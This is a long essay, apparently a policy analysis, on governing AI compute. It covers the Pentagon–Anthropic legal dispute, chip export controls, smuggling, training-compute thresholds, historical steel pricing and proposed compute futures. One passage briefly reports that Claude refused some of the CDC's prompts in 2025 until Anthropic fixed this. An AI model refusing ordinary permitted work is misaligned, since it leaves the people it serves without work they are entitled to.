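Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He didn't carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. A formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning the Pentagon official whose memo had called the company a "hostile party" emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here".

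The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures that month and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had applied a law about sabotage by an adversary too broadly. Anthropic cannot alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

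The appeals court in Washington, D.C., went the other way. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the second law, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military functions, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's finding about installed models doesn't fully resolve this worry, because a developer could change the next model before delivering it. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but testers can miss things. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the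 hearing in May. That concern applies to every supplier's models, so the case against Anthropic in particular depends on how much weight its refusal and its public criticism should carry.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

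### An existing service or a different model

No court has decided whether Hegseth could have used the Defense Production Act as he threatened. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, published the day after the ultimatum, argued that the answer depended on whether the Pentagon wanted the same Claude without the contractual restrictions or wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove them from the model itself. (He later filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the Washington case.) Reports of the threat differed on this. According to the California court, Hegseth spoke of compelling Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions, but a senior official told Axios that the idea was to force the company to adapt its model.

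Rozenshtein considers the first demand a close question that leans towards the government. The government could argue that Claude would be the same software under different contract terms, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it sells no one an unrestricted Claude. The facts in the California case help the government, because the restrictions on military use were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so removing them would not have required any change to the code.

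The second demand is harder to fit into the Act. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress meant to make companies produce goods they don't ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Judges have also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from vague wording. Retraining could also raise a free speech problem if courts decide that a developer's choices about how its model behaves are a form of expression.

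The two demands could also be hard to separate. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. If the Pentagon won an unrestricted contract and Claude then declined a task, the dispute would shift from the contract to how Claude is trained.

A law for allocating scarce steel fits this case poorly because Claude was not scarce in the same way. Steel used for a tank can't also be used for a car, so somebody has to decide who goes without. Anthropic could give the Pentagon a copy of Claude without taking it from another customer, although running it does use scarce chips. The Pentagon wasn't waiting behind other customers, so giving it priority would have achieved nothing.

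An order to retrain would also differ from an order for steel in other ways. An inspector can weigh a delivery of steel and test its grade, and another mill can usually fill the order if the first one won't. Officials and Anthropic would first have to agree on what a retrained model should do, and its performance in combat would remain uncertain however carefully the company followed instructions. A court would have little to measure when deciding whether the company had complied. If Amodei was right that the technology wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, compelled retraining might not produce what the government ordered.

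The government's case is better than this contrast suggests. Priority ratings routinely cover aircraft and missiles built to the military's specifications. In 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never made before. GM was already preparing to produce them and didn't fight the order, so the order shows that officials have read the Act broadly but not that a court would agree. The Act's definition of services also includes the development of a critical technology, which could describe retraining quite well.

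Another argument concerns who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful military operations. Joel Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a group sympathetic to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful uses. This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Amodei had offered to help it do, but a weaker reason for making Anthropic's engineers build a model that the company thinks is unsafe. Rozenshtein would rather have Congress write rules for military AI, so that neither the Pentagon nor a supplier sets them during a contract negotiation.

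He also pointed out that a credible threat could work even if the government would lose in court. By the time of the ultimatum, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

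## Trade controls and customer checks, from steel tariffs to AI chips

Priority orders determine who inside a country gets a scarce material first. Governments that think a material is strategic also control trade in it, either to keep out cheap foreign supply so that their own producers survive or to stop those producers from supplying a rival. The United States has mostly tried to limit steel imports and AI chip exports.

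### Steel tariffs

American limits on steel imports go back to 1969, when Japanese and European producers agreed to restrict their shipments so that Congress wouldn't impose quotas. President Reagan negotiated similar limits with more countries in the 1980s. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% in 2002 and dropped them the next year, after the World Trade Organization ruled against them.

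President Trump imposed the 2018 tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports of a good if a Commerce Department investigation finds that they "threaten to impair the national security". He put a 25% tariff on steel and 10% on aluminium, although his defence secretary had told the Commerce Department that the military needed only about 3% of American output. The department argued that mills can't survive on military orders alone, and that a country that loses its mills can't rebuild them quickly in a war. Trump raised the steel tariff to 50% for most countries in June 2025.

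The US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, estimated in *Economic Impact of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs on U.S. Industries* (2023) that the tariffs reduced imports of the affected steel by 24% and raised the average price of steel in the United States by about 2.4%. American steel and aluminium producers produced roughly $2.2 billion more a year between 2018 and 2021 than they otherwise would have, while the industries that buy those metals, such as makers of machinery, tools and car parts, produced about $3.4 billion less. These figures don't include the value of having mills available in a war, which was the official reason for the tariffs, so they aren't enough to judge whether the policy was worthwhile.

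Many governments reasoned the same way about their own mills and subsidised them, and the world now has far more steelmaking capacity than it needs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the surplus at about 600 million tonnes in 2024, more than seven times what American mills produce in a year. Susan Aaronson, who studies trade and digital policy at George Washington University, warns that national subsidies for AI could produce a similar surplus, with each government paying for capacity that makes sense only if the others don't build theirs.

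A glut of compute would probably clear faster than a glut of steel. A blast furnace lasts for decades and may employ half a town, so governments keep it running at a loss. A data centre employs few people, and its chips are out of date within a few years. Cheap surplus compute would help the companies that rent it but hurt taxpayers, investors and any domestic chip or cloud company that the subsidies were meant to build up.

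### Why governments can control compute

Tariffs protect producers at home. Denying steel to a rival is much harder, because dozens of countries make it and a buyer whom one refuses can go to another. AI chips are different. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, which are data and algorithms:

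- **It is detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town.
- **It is excludable.** A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, while anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can pass it on.
- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform.
- **Few firms make it.** Besides Nvidia and TSMC, the supply depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, which sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

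Each of these has a weak point. A chip worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in hand luggage, so smuggling is profitable. A company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country over the internet. Better training methods let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, and so with fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend controls only on compute at very large scale, where chips are hardest to hide or replace.

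### American chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted AI chips on 7 October 2022. Chips needed a licence for export to China if both their processing speed and the speed of their links to other chips exceeded set limits, as with Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which computed just as fast but had slower links. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, so both chips needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the weaker H20. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

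In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend export controls on AI chips to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and most others got a national quota, by default about 50,000 H100s over three years. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chip companies and many middle-tier countries objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never took practical effect.

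Trump then eased the limits on China. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on the bureau's measure of total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The seller must also meet several conditions, besides the certificate about American supply that echoed the GAIN AI Act:

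- Its shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, in the United States, before export.
- The buyer must screen people who use the chips remotely, and the seller must give the government a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

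Chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. In January 2026 Trump again used Section 232, which Congress wrote to protect domestic industry from imports, to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that included the H200. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres but raises money from sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects its share when the chips enter the country.

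### What has reached China

Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the exports were "trivial", although Commerce had already approved about ten Chinese buyers (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then said it had stopped shipping.

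The Chinese government seems to have been the main obstacle. It has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts would come to only $4,000 for each of those chips, a small fraction of the usual price, so Nvidia must have booked most of the sales at another time or not at all. Either way, China was protecting Huawei from foreign competition, as the United States has protected its steelmakers, even though China's own internet companies wanted more compute than they could get.

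Smuggling may have supplied much more. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, put the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is very roughly 750,000 to a million chips if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server.

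Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from customs records. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as Taiwanese in the Chinese figures and as a sale to Malaysia in the Taiwanese ones. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone can lawfully sell to China. Prices are stronger evidence. Shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for an ordinary server, and the average jumped in 2026. They count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. Licensed H200s could explain some of it, but Nvidia's reported sales of those are much smaller.

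This evidence makes it hard to believe that the controls cut China off, but it doesn't show that they failed, because China might have bought several times as many chips without them. Smugglers charge more, deliver irregularly and can't offer Nvidia's technical support. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than any shortage of money. But the controls also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to train models efficiently and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and both effects will probably outlast any particular rule.

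### Renting chips and checking customers

For years a Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network isn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays where it is and the customer receives only results. This made sense when the worry was equipment and software leaving the country, but it makes less sense if the computation itself is worth controlling.

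Officials first tried to address this with identity checks like those banks run on new customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities by collecting names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Under the proposal, the government could have found out who was renting compute, but the rentals would still have been allowed. Cloud companies objected to the cost and the risk of driving customers to foreign competitors, and the proposal had not become a final rule when Biden left office.

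The checks now in force come from the export rules. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips follows companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country wherever their subsidiaries operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That covered chips a Chinese subsidiary bought in Malaysia but not those it rented there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, covers rentals too. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order has replaced the term.)

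The rule is written as an export control. It requires a licence to send or transfer chips when the sender knows that an overseas data centre will use them to give a Chinese-headquartered company a significant volume of compute. A data centre that later takes on such a customer needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such a customer must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Data centres, chip factories and exporters must all investigate who owns and controls their customers. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-headquartered companies, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule.

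According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis for the law firm's clients, a volume above 12 million TPP is significant. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by 2026 standards. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that operators have linked to work as one. A Chinese company could perhaps stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model across them, because training needs very fast links between chips, but it could run a finished model for millions of users.

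Customer checks also depend on what a data centre can find out. A company registered in Singapore may have an owner in Shenzhen who isn't named in any public document, and whether a licence is required depends on the sender's "knowledge". The rule is aimed at data centres abroad, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from China. Still, the rule has changed behaviour quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, that banks put related loans on hold, and that data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

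Congress may go further within weeks. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly signalled support for the first time for a set of chip bills that senators want in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Another proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would write control over remote access into the export law, so that the power wouldn't depend on how BIS interprets "export".

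The Chip Security Act, which negotiators have also considered for the defence bill, targets smuggling. Commerce would have a year to require that exported chips carry a mechanism for detecting whether they have been diverted. One option is a timed exchange, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a coded question and the chip returns a reply that only it could produce. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, since the network may be congested. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March would also accept "periodic" inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. That seems right, and it is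 why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice.

### Compute thresholds

Besides determining who may have chips under export rules, compute determines which models need extra scrutiny under other laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). American measures have mostly used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, including the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. Most of the duties that apply above these thresholds come from product safety rules.

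The total depends on four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. The total is:

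10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25

This model is over the European line and about a third of the way to the American one. The time needed to reach each line, on the same assumptions, falls in proportion to the number of chips:

| Cluster | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 760 chips (the limit in the November rental rule) | 380 | 3,800 |
| 10,000 chips | 29 | 290 |
| 100,000 chips | 3 | 29 |

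The rental limit is much stricter than either threshold for models. A customer renting just under the limit would need more than a year to train a model that European law presumes to be risky.

Lawmakers use the total number of arithmetic operations in training as a stand-in for capabilities that are harder to measure. A developer can estimate this total before training starts but can test the model only afterwards, and tests of dangerous abilities are disputed and easy to get wrong. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Because a large training run costs many millions of dollars, the threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the threshold on these grounds as a first filter, which should lead to closer examination and not decide on its own what a developer must do.

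Even in that role, the number has become less reliable. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in late 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. By the formula above, that comes to about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold. V3 matched or beat GPT-4 on many benchmarks, though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 in 2022. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with far fewer operations. Whether a law catches this depends on whether it counts the compute that produced the answers.

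A training total also leaves out the compute a customer uses on a hard problem. That compute matters more than it did because, since late 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them reason at length before answering. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen even if its training took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for such models. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work.

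Hooker's case is strong against using a compute threshold to measure danger, but weaker against using one to find the largest developers, because the companies with the most capable models still spend more on compute than almost anyone else. The European Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose one.

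Whether the thresholds should rise or fall over time depends on their purpose. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, a level that only one or two had reached at the start of 2023. If the thresholds are meant to single out a handful of leading developers, governments will have to keep raising them. But a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 is probably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, so a threshold meant to track danger would have to come down.

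## Price publication and exchange trading, from steel to computing power

Priority orders and export licences let officials decide who gets a scarce material. A government can instead leave allocation to the market and concentrate on preventing false or rigged prices. Published prices help customers compare offers, but they also let sellers see what their rivals charge, and for decades American steelmakers used them to avoid competing.

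### Pittsburgh plus

In the early twentieth century, American mills priced most rolled steel as if it came from Pittsburgh. A buyer paid the Pittsburgh price plus rail freight from Pittsburgh to his town, even if the steel came from a nearby mill.

Suppose the Pittsburgh price was $40 a ton and freight from there to Chicago was $8. A Chicago manufacturer paid $48. If the steel actually came from US Steel's works at Gary, Indiana, about 25 miles away, the real freight might be $1, so the Gary mill kept $47. Buyers called the other $7 "phantom freight", because no railway ever received it. The formula worked against the Gary mill when it sold further east. If its freight was $6 to Cleveland and $8 to Pittsburgh, the results were:

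| Buyer's city | Price the buyer paid | Pittsburgh mill kept | Gary mill kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | $48 | $40 | $47 |
| Cleveland | $44 | $40 | $38 |
| Pittsburgh | $40 | $40 | $32 |

A Chicago maker of farm machinery therefore paid $8 a ton more for steel than a competitor in Pittsburgh, even though there was a steelworks nearby.

The formula also made it easy for mills to match each other's prices. To quote for an order, a mill took the Pittsburgh price, which US Steel usually set and the whole trade knew, and added the railways' published freight rate and standard charges for unusual sizes and grades. Any mill could work out what every other mill would quote in any town in the country without speaking to them. If each mill had set its own price at its own gate, it would have had to guess its rivals' bids, and would sometimes have guessed low.

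The government had already tried to break up the company at the centre of this system. US Steel made about two-thirds of the country's steel when bankers put it together in 1901. Its share had fallen to about half by the time the Justice Department sued a decade later. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled for the company by four votes to three. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that "the law does not make mere size an offence". US Steel's executives had met with competitors to agree on prices, but had stopped before the suit. McKenna treated those meetings as evidence that the company had been too weak to control prices alone. This is an odd argument, because customers pay the same high price whether one company sets it or ten agree on it.

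The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, then challenged the pricing method. Steel users in the Midwest had complained about it for years. In July 1924 the FTC ordered US Steel to stop quoting Pittsburgh prices for steel it made elsewhere. The company promised to comply as far as practicable, and the industry added more "basing points", such as Chicago. Buyers now paid the lowest available total of base price plus freight. This removed some of the phantom freight, but every mill could still calculate the same price.

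Cement companies used a similar system. In April 1936 the government opened sealed bids from eleven companies to deliver 6,000 barrels of cement to Tucumcari, New Mexico. All eleven had bid $3.286854 a barrel. The FTC found that the industry's trade association, the Cement Institute, had distributed common tables of freight rates. It also found that when a company cut prices, members punished it by making its plant a basing point against its will and lowering the price there, so that it had to sell cheaply to everyone nearby.

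Economists testified for the companies that competition alone could produce identical prices. This is a serious argument, because cement is much the same whoever makes it, so no seller can charge more than another in the same town. But competition doesn't explain the freight tables or the punishments. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cement Institute* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the industry, and the big steelmakers dropped basing points that summer.

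Even so, steel prices stayed very close together. In April 1962 US Steel announced an increase of $6 a ton, and most of the other large mills announced the same increase within about a day. They withdrew it that week only because President Kennedy attacked them in public. With a few large sellers and a public price list, the mills hardly needed a formula to match each other's prices.

Exchange trading in steel came much later. In 2008 the New York Mercantile Exchange, now part of CME Group, introduced futures on hot-rolled coil, a standard type of sheet steel. They settle against a weekly index that the research firm CRU compiles from sales reported by buyers and sellers. CME now wants to introduce similar futures for time on computer chips.

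### Futures on chip-hours

In August 2026, CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out the terms of two contracts, one following the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip and the other that of the newer B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, equal to one graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work) running nonstop for an average month. A one-cent change in the hourly rent therefore changes a contract's value by $7.30. CME planned to list contracts for each of the next 36 months and to settle them in cash, with no delivery of chips.

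Suppose a company plans to train a model on 1,000 H100s for all of next March. It needs 730,000 GPU-hours, so it buys 1,000 March contracts at $2.75. If the index is above $2.75 in March, the company receives the difference, and if it is below, the company pays the difference. The seller might be a cloud company worried that rents will fall. The table shows the buyer's costs if it rents the chips in March.

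| Index in March | Rent the company pays per hour | Rental bill | Gain or loss on futures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | $3.50 | $2,555,000 | +$547,500 | $2,007,500 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $1,460,000 | −$547,500 | $2,007,500 |
| $3.00 | $3.50 | $2,555,000 | +$182,500 | $2,372,500 |

In the first two cases the company pays what it planned plus about $6,850 in exchange fees. In the third it pays $365,000 more than planned, because its own rent rose faster than the index.

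The third case could be common. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* describes the indexes as tracking on-demand prices, which customers pay when they rent by the hour without a commitment, but a company training a large model often reserves its chips months ahead at a negotiated price.

Futures also wouldn't guarantee that the company gets any chips. If every cloud is full in March, it will have the $547,500 but won't be able to train its model. A reservation fixes both the price and the supply, so many companies will probably prefer one. A buyer of futures, though, can sell them if its plans change and doesn't have to commit to one provider. But exchanges collect losses as they build up, so in the second case the company would have to pay $547,500 before it had saved anything on rent. A large company could manage this more easily than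 a start-up.

Sellers may gain more, because a data centre owner who has sold futures for the next three years can show a bank a more predictable income, and might borrow more cheaply and build more. Kutler (2026) reports in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* that Don Wilson, who runs the trading firm DRW, thinks tools for managing risk in compute would help reduce the cost of capital. DRW backs Silicon Data, which publishes CME's indexes, so Wilson has an interest in the contracts going ahead.

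Other exchanges have different designs. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) plans contracts on indexes from the company Ornn, which uses only completed transactions. The contracts could cover the H100, H200 and B200, and also the RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells mainly to gamers. They would also settle in cash, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans compute futures contracts*. Markets Media's *Architect Financial to Launch U.S. Futures Exchange* (2026) reported that Architect Financial Technologies bought a licensed exchange in May so that it could offer futures and options on chips from several manufacturers. In July, Architect Financial Technologies (2026) announced a network to connect its contracts with the delivery of actual GPU capacity. Delivery would help a company whose cloud provider has no spare capacity, but somebody would have to define exactly what counts as delivering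 an H100-hour.

### The CFTC's questions

An American exchange can list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law, or it can ask the agency to approve the contract first. Either way, the exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". If a contract settles in cash, its settlement price should be reliable, public and timely, and come from an actively traded market.

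The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, supports these contracts. He said that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute", according to *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, an analysis for the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026). But in its August request for comment, the CFTC proposed no new rules and asked for evidence on several reasons why compute might not be ready for such contracts.

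Futures trading grew up around grain, and the Chicago elevators mixed wheat of the same grade from many farms. According to a 1982 Supreme Court opinion quoted by the CFTC, "the only variable was price" once exchanges had fixed the quantity, quality, time and place of delivery. An hour of compute has more variables, such as the provider and the region, which makes it harder to standardise. The grouping of the chips also matters, because a thousand H100s in one building can do work that a thousand scattered ones can't. Contracts for tokens would have a similar problem, since a million tokens from a leading model are worth far more than a million from a small one.

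CME planned its first H100 contracts with expiry dates as late as September 2029, about seven years after the chip went on sale. Because chips go out of date, an exchange that lists compute contracts will have to keep adding contracts for newer chips, and traders may abandon the old contracts before they expire.

When CME Group (2026) announced the contracts, Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, complained that private deals meant two companies could pay wildly different prices for the same capacity and never find out. She sees this as the reason to publish a benchmark, but it is also a reason to doubt the benchmark, because an index can't include prices that nobody discloses. The CFTC asked whether it should allow trading on a price based on data it may not be able to observe or verify.

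Some indexes use the prices that cloud providers advertise, which the providers can change at any time. Suppose an index is the simple average of ten providers' posted rates, and one of them has bought futures on 10 million GPU-hours, or about 13,700 contracts. If it raises its posted rate from $3 to $4, the index rises by 10 cents and the provider makes $1 million on its futures. If most of its customers have private contracts, hardly anyone pays the new rate, so the increase costs the provider very little.

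An index can guard against this by ignoring outliers or by counting only real sales, as Ornn does. A provider would then have to make real trades at the wrong price, which costs money. But the CFTC pointed out that a provider might also move its capacity onto or off the marketplace an index tracks, or decline to trade while the index is collecting prices. An index that counts only completed, visible sales also uses fewer prices, so each one affects the index more.

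The usual defence is to limit how many contracts one trader can hold. Regulators base the limit partly on the supply available for delivery, which is hard to estimate for compute because customers have already reserved much of the capacity under private contracts.

### Steel and electricity as precedents

Posted steel prices accurately showed what nearly every mill would charge, and sellers used them to keep prices up. Posted compute prices are a much less reliable guide, as October's 29% gap between advertised and transaction prices for the H100 suggests, so the immediate danger with compute is a misleading index.

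The steel problem could still arise later if good indexes make compute prices easy to see. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers bargain. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, and concluded that publication had probably helped the sellers coordinate. A compute index that averages prices across many providers reveals less, because it doesn't show what any one rival charged, but it would reveal more if a few large providers supplied most of the data. The CFTC asked how futures might change the way providers set posted rates, price private reservations and allocate capacity among customers.

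Electricity is the more encouraging precedent. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), a law firm's summary of the request, notes that compute contracts resemble those for power and generating capacity. Exchanges have traded electricity futures since the 1990s, although nobody can store power cheaply in bulk. A trader who thinks next March's wheat is too expensive can buy wheat now, store it and sell it in March, which keeps the two prices in line. Nobody can do that with power or chip time, so the March price is only a forecast. Prices can also jump in a shortage because there is no stockpile to draw on.

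In much of the United States, a grid operator auctions wholesale power and publishes the price at each location, and futures can settle on that price. Compute has no such operator. A kilowatt-hour is also the same whoever generates it. The electricity example shows that futures can work without storage, but it offers little guidance on dealing with hidden prices or differences between chips.

### Replies and delay

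Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that more than 100 people and organisations answered the request. Lai (2026) reports in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* that Ornn asked the agency to apply the existing law "in a principles-based manner" and leave room for well-designed contracts. Ornn has the same kind of interest as DRW, because its index would be the basis of ICE's contracts, but its position is reasonable. The law already bans contracts that are easy to manipulate. An exchange shouldn't list a compute contract unless it can show that its index is sound, and if it can, it doesn't need a special rule for compute.

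In August, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected that CME's contracts faced a long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered something similar, according to Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. He had a point about consistency, since an index that is easy to move is a problem on either exchange, but that could equally be a reason to scrutinize Kalshi more closely.

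CME planned to start trading the contracts on 5 October, but the CFTC collected comments until the 20th. The agency's review period ended on 9 November, and there seems to have been no public decision by early December. On 18 November, exchanges including Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). Investors don't seem to expect a refusal, since they put $45 million into Compute Desk, which supplies Architect's indexes and is building technology for physical delivery.

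### The limits of commodity law

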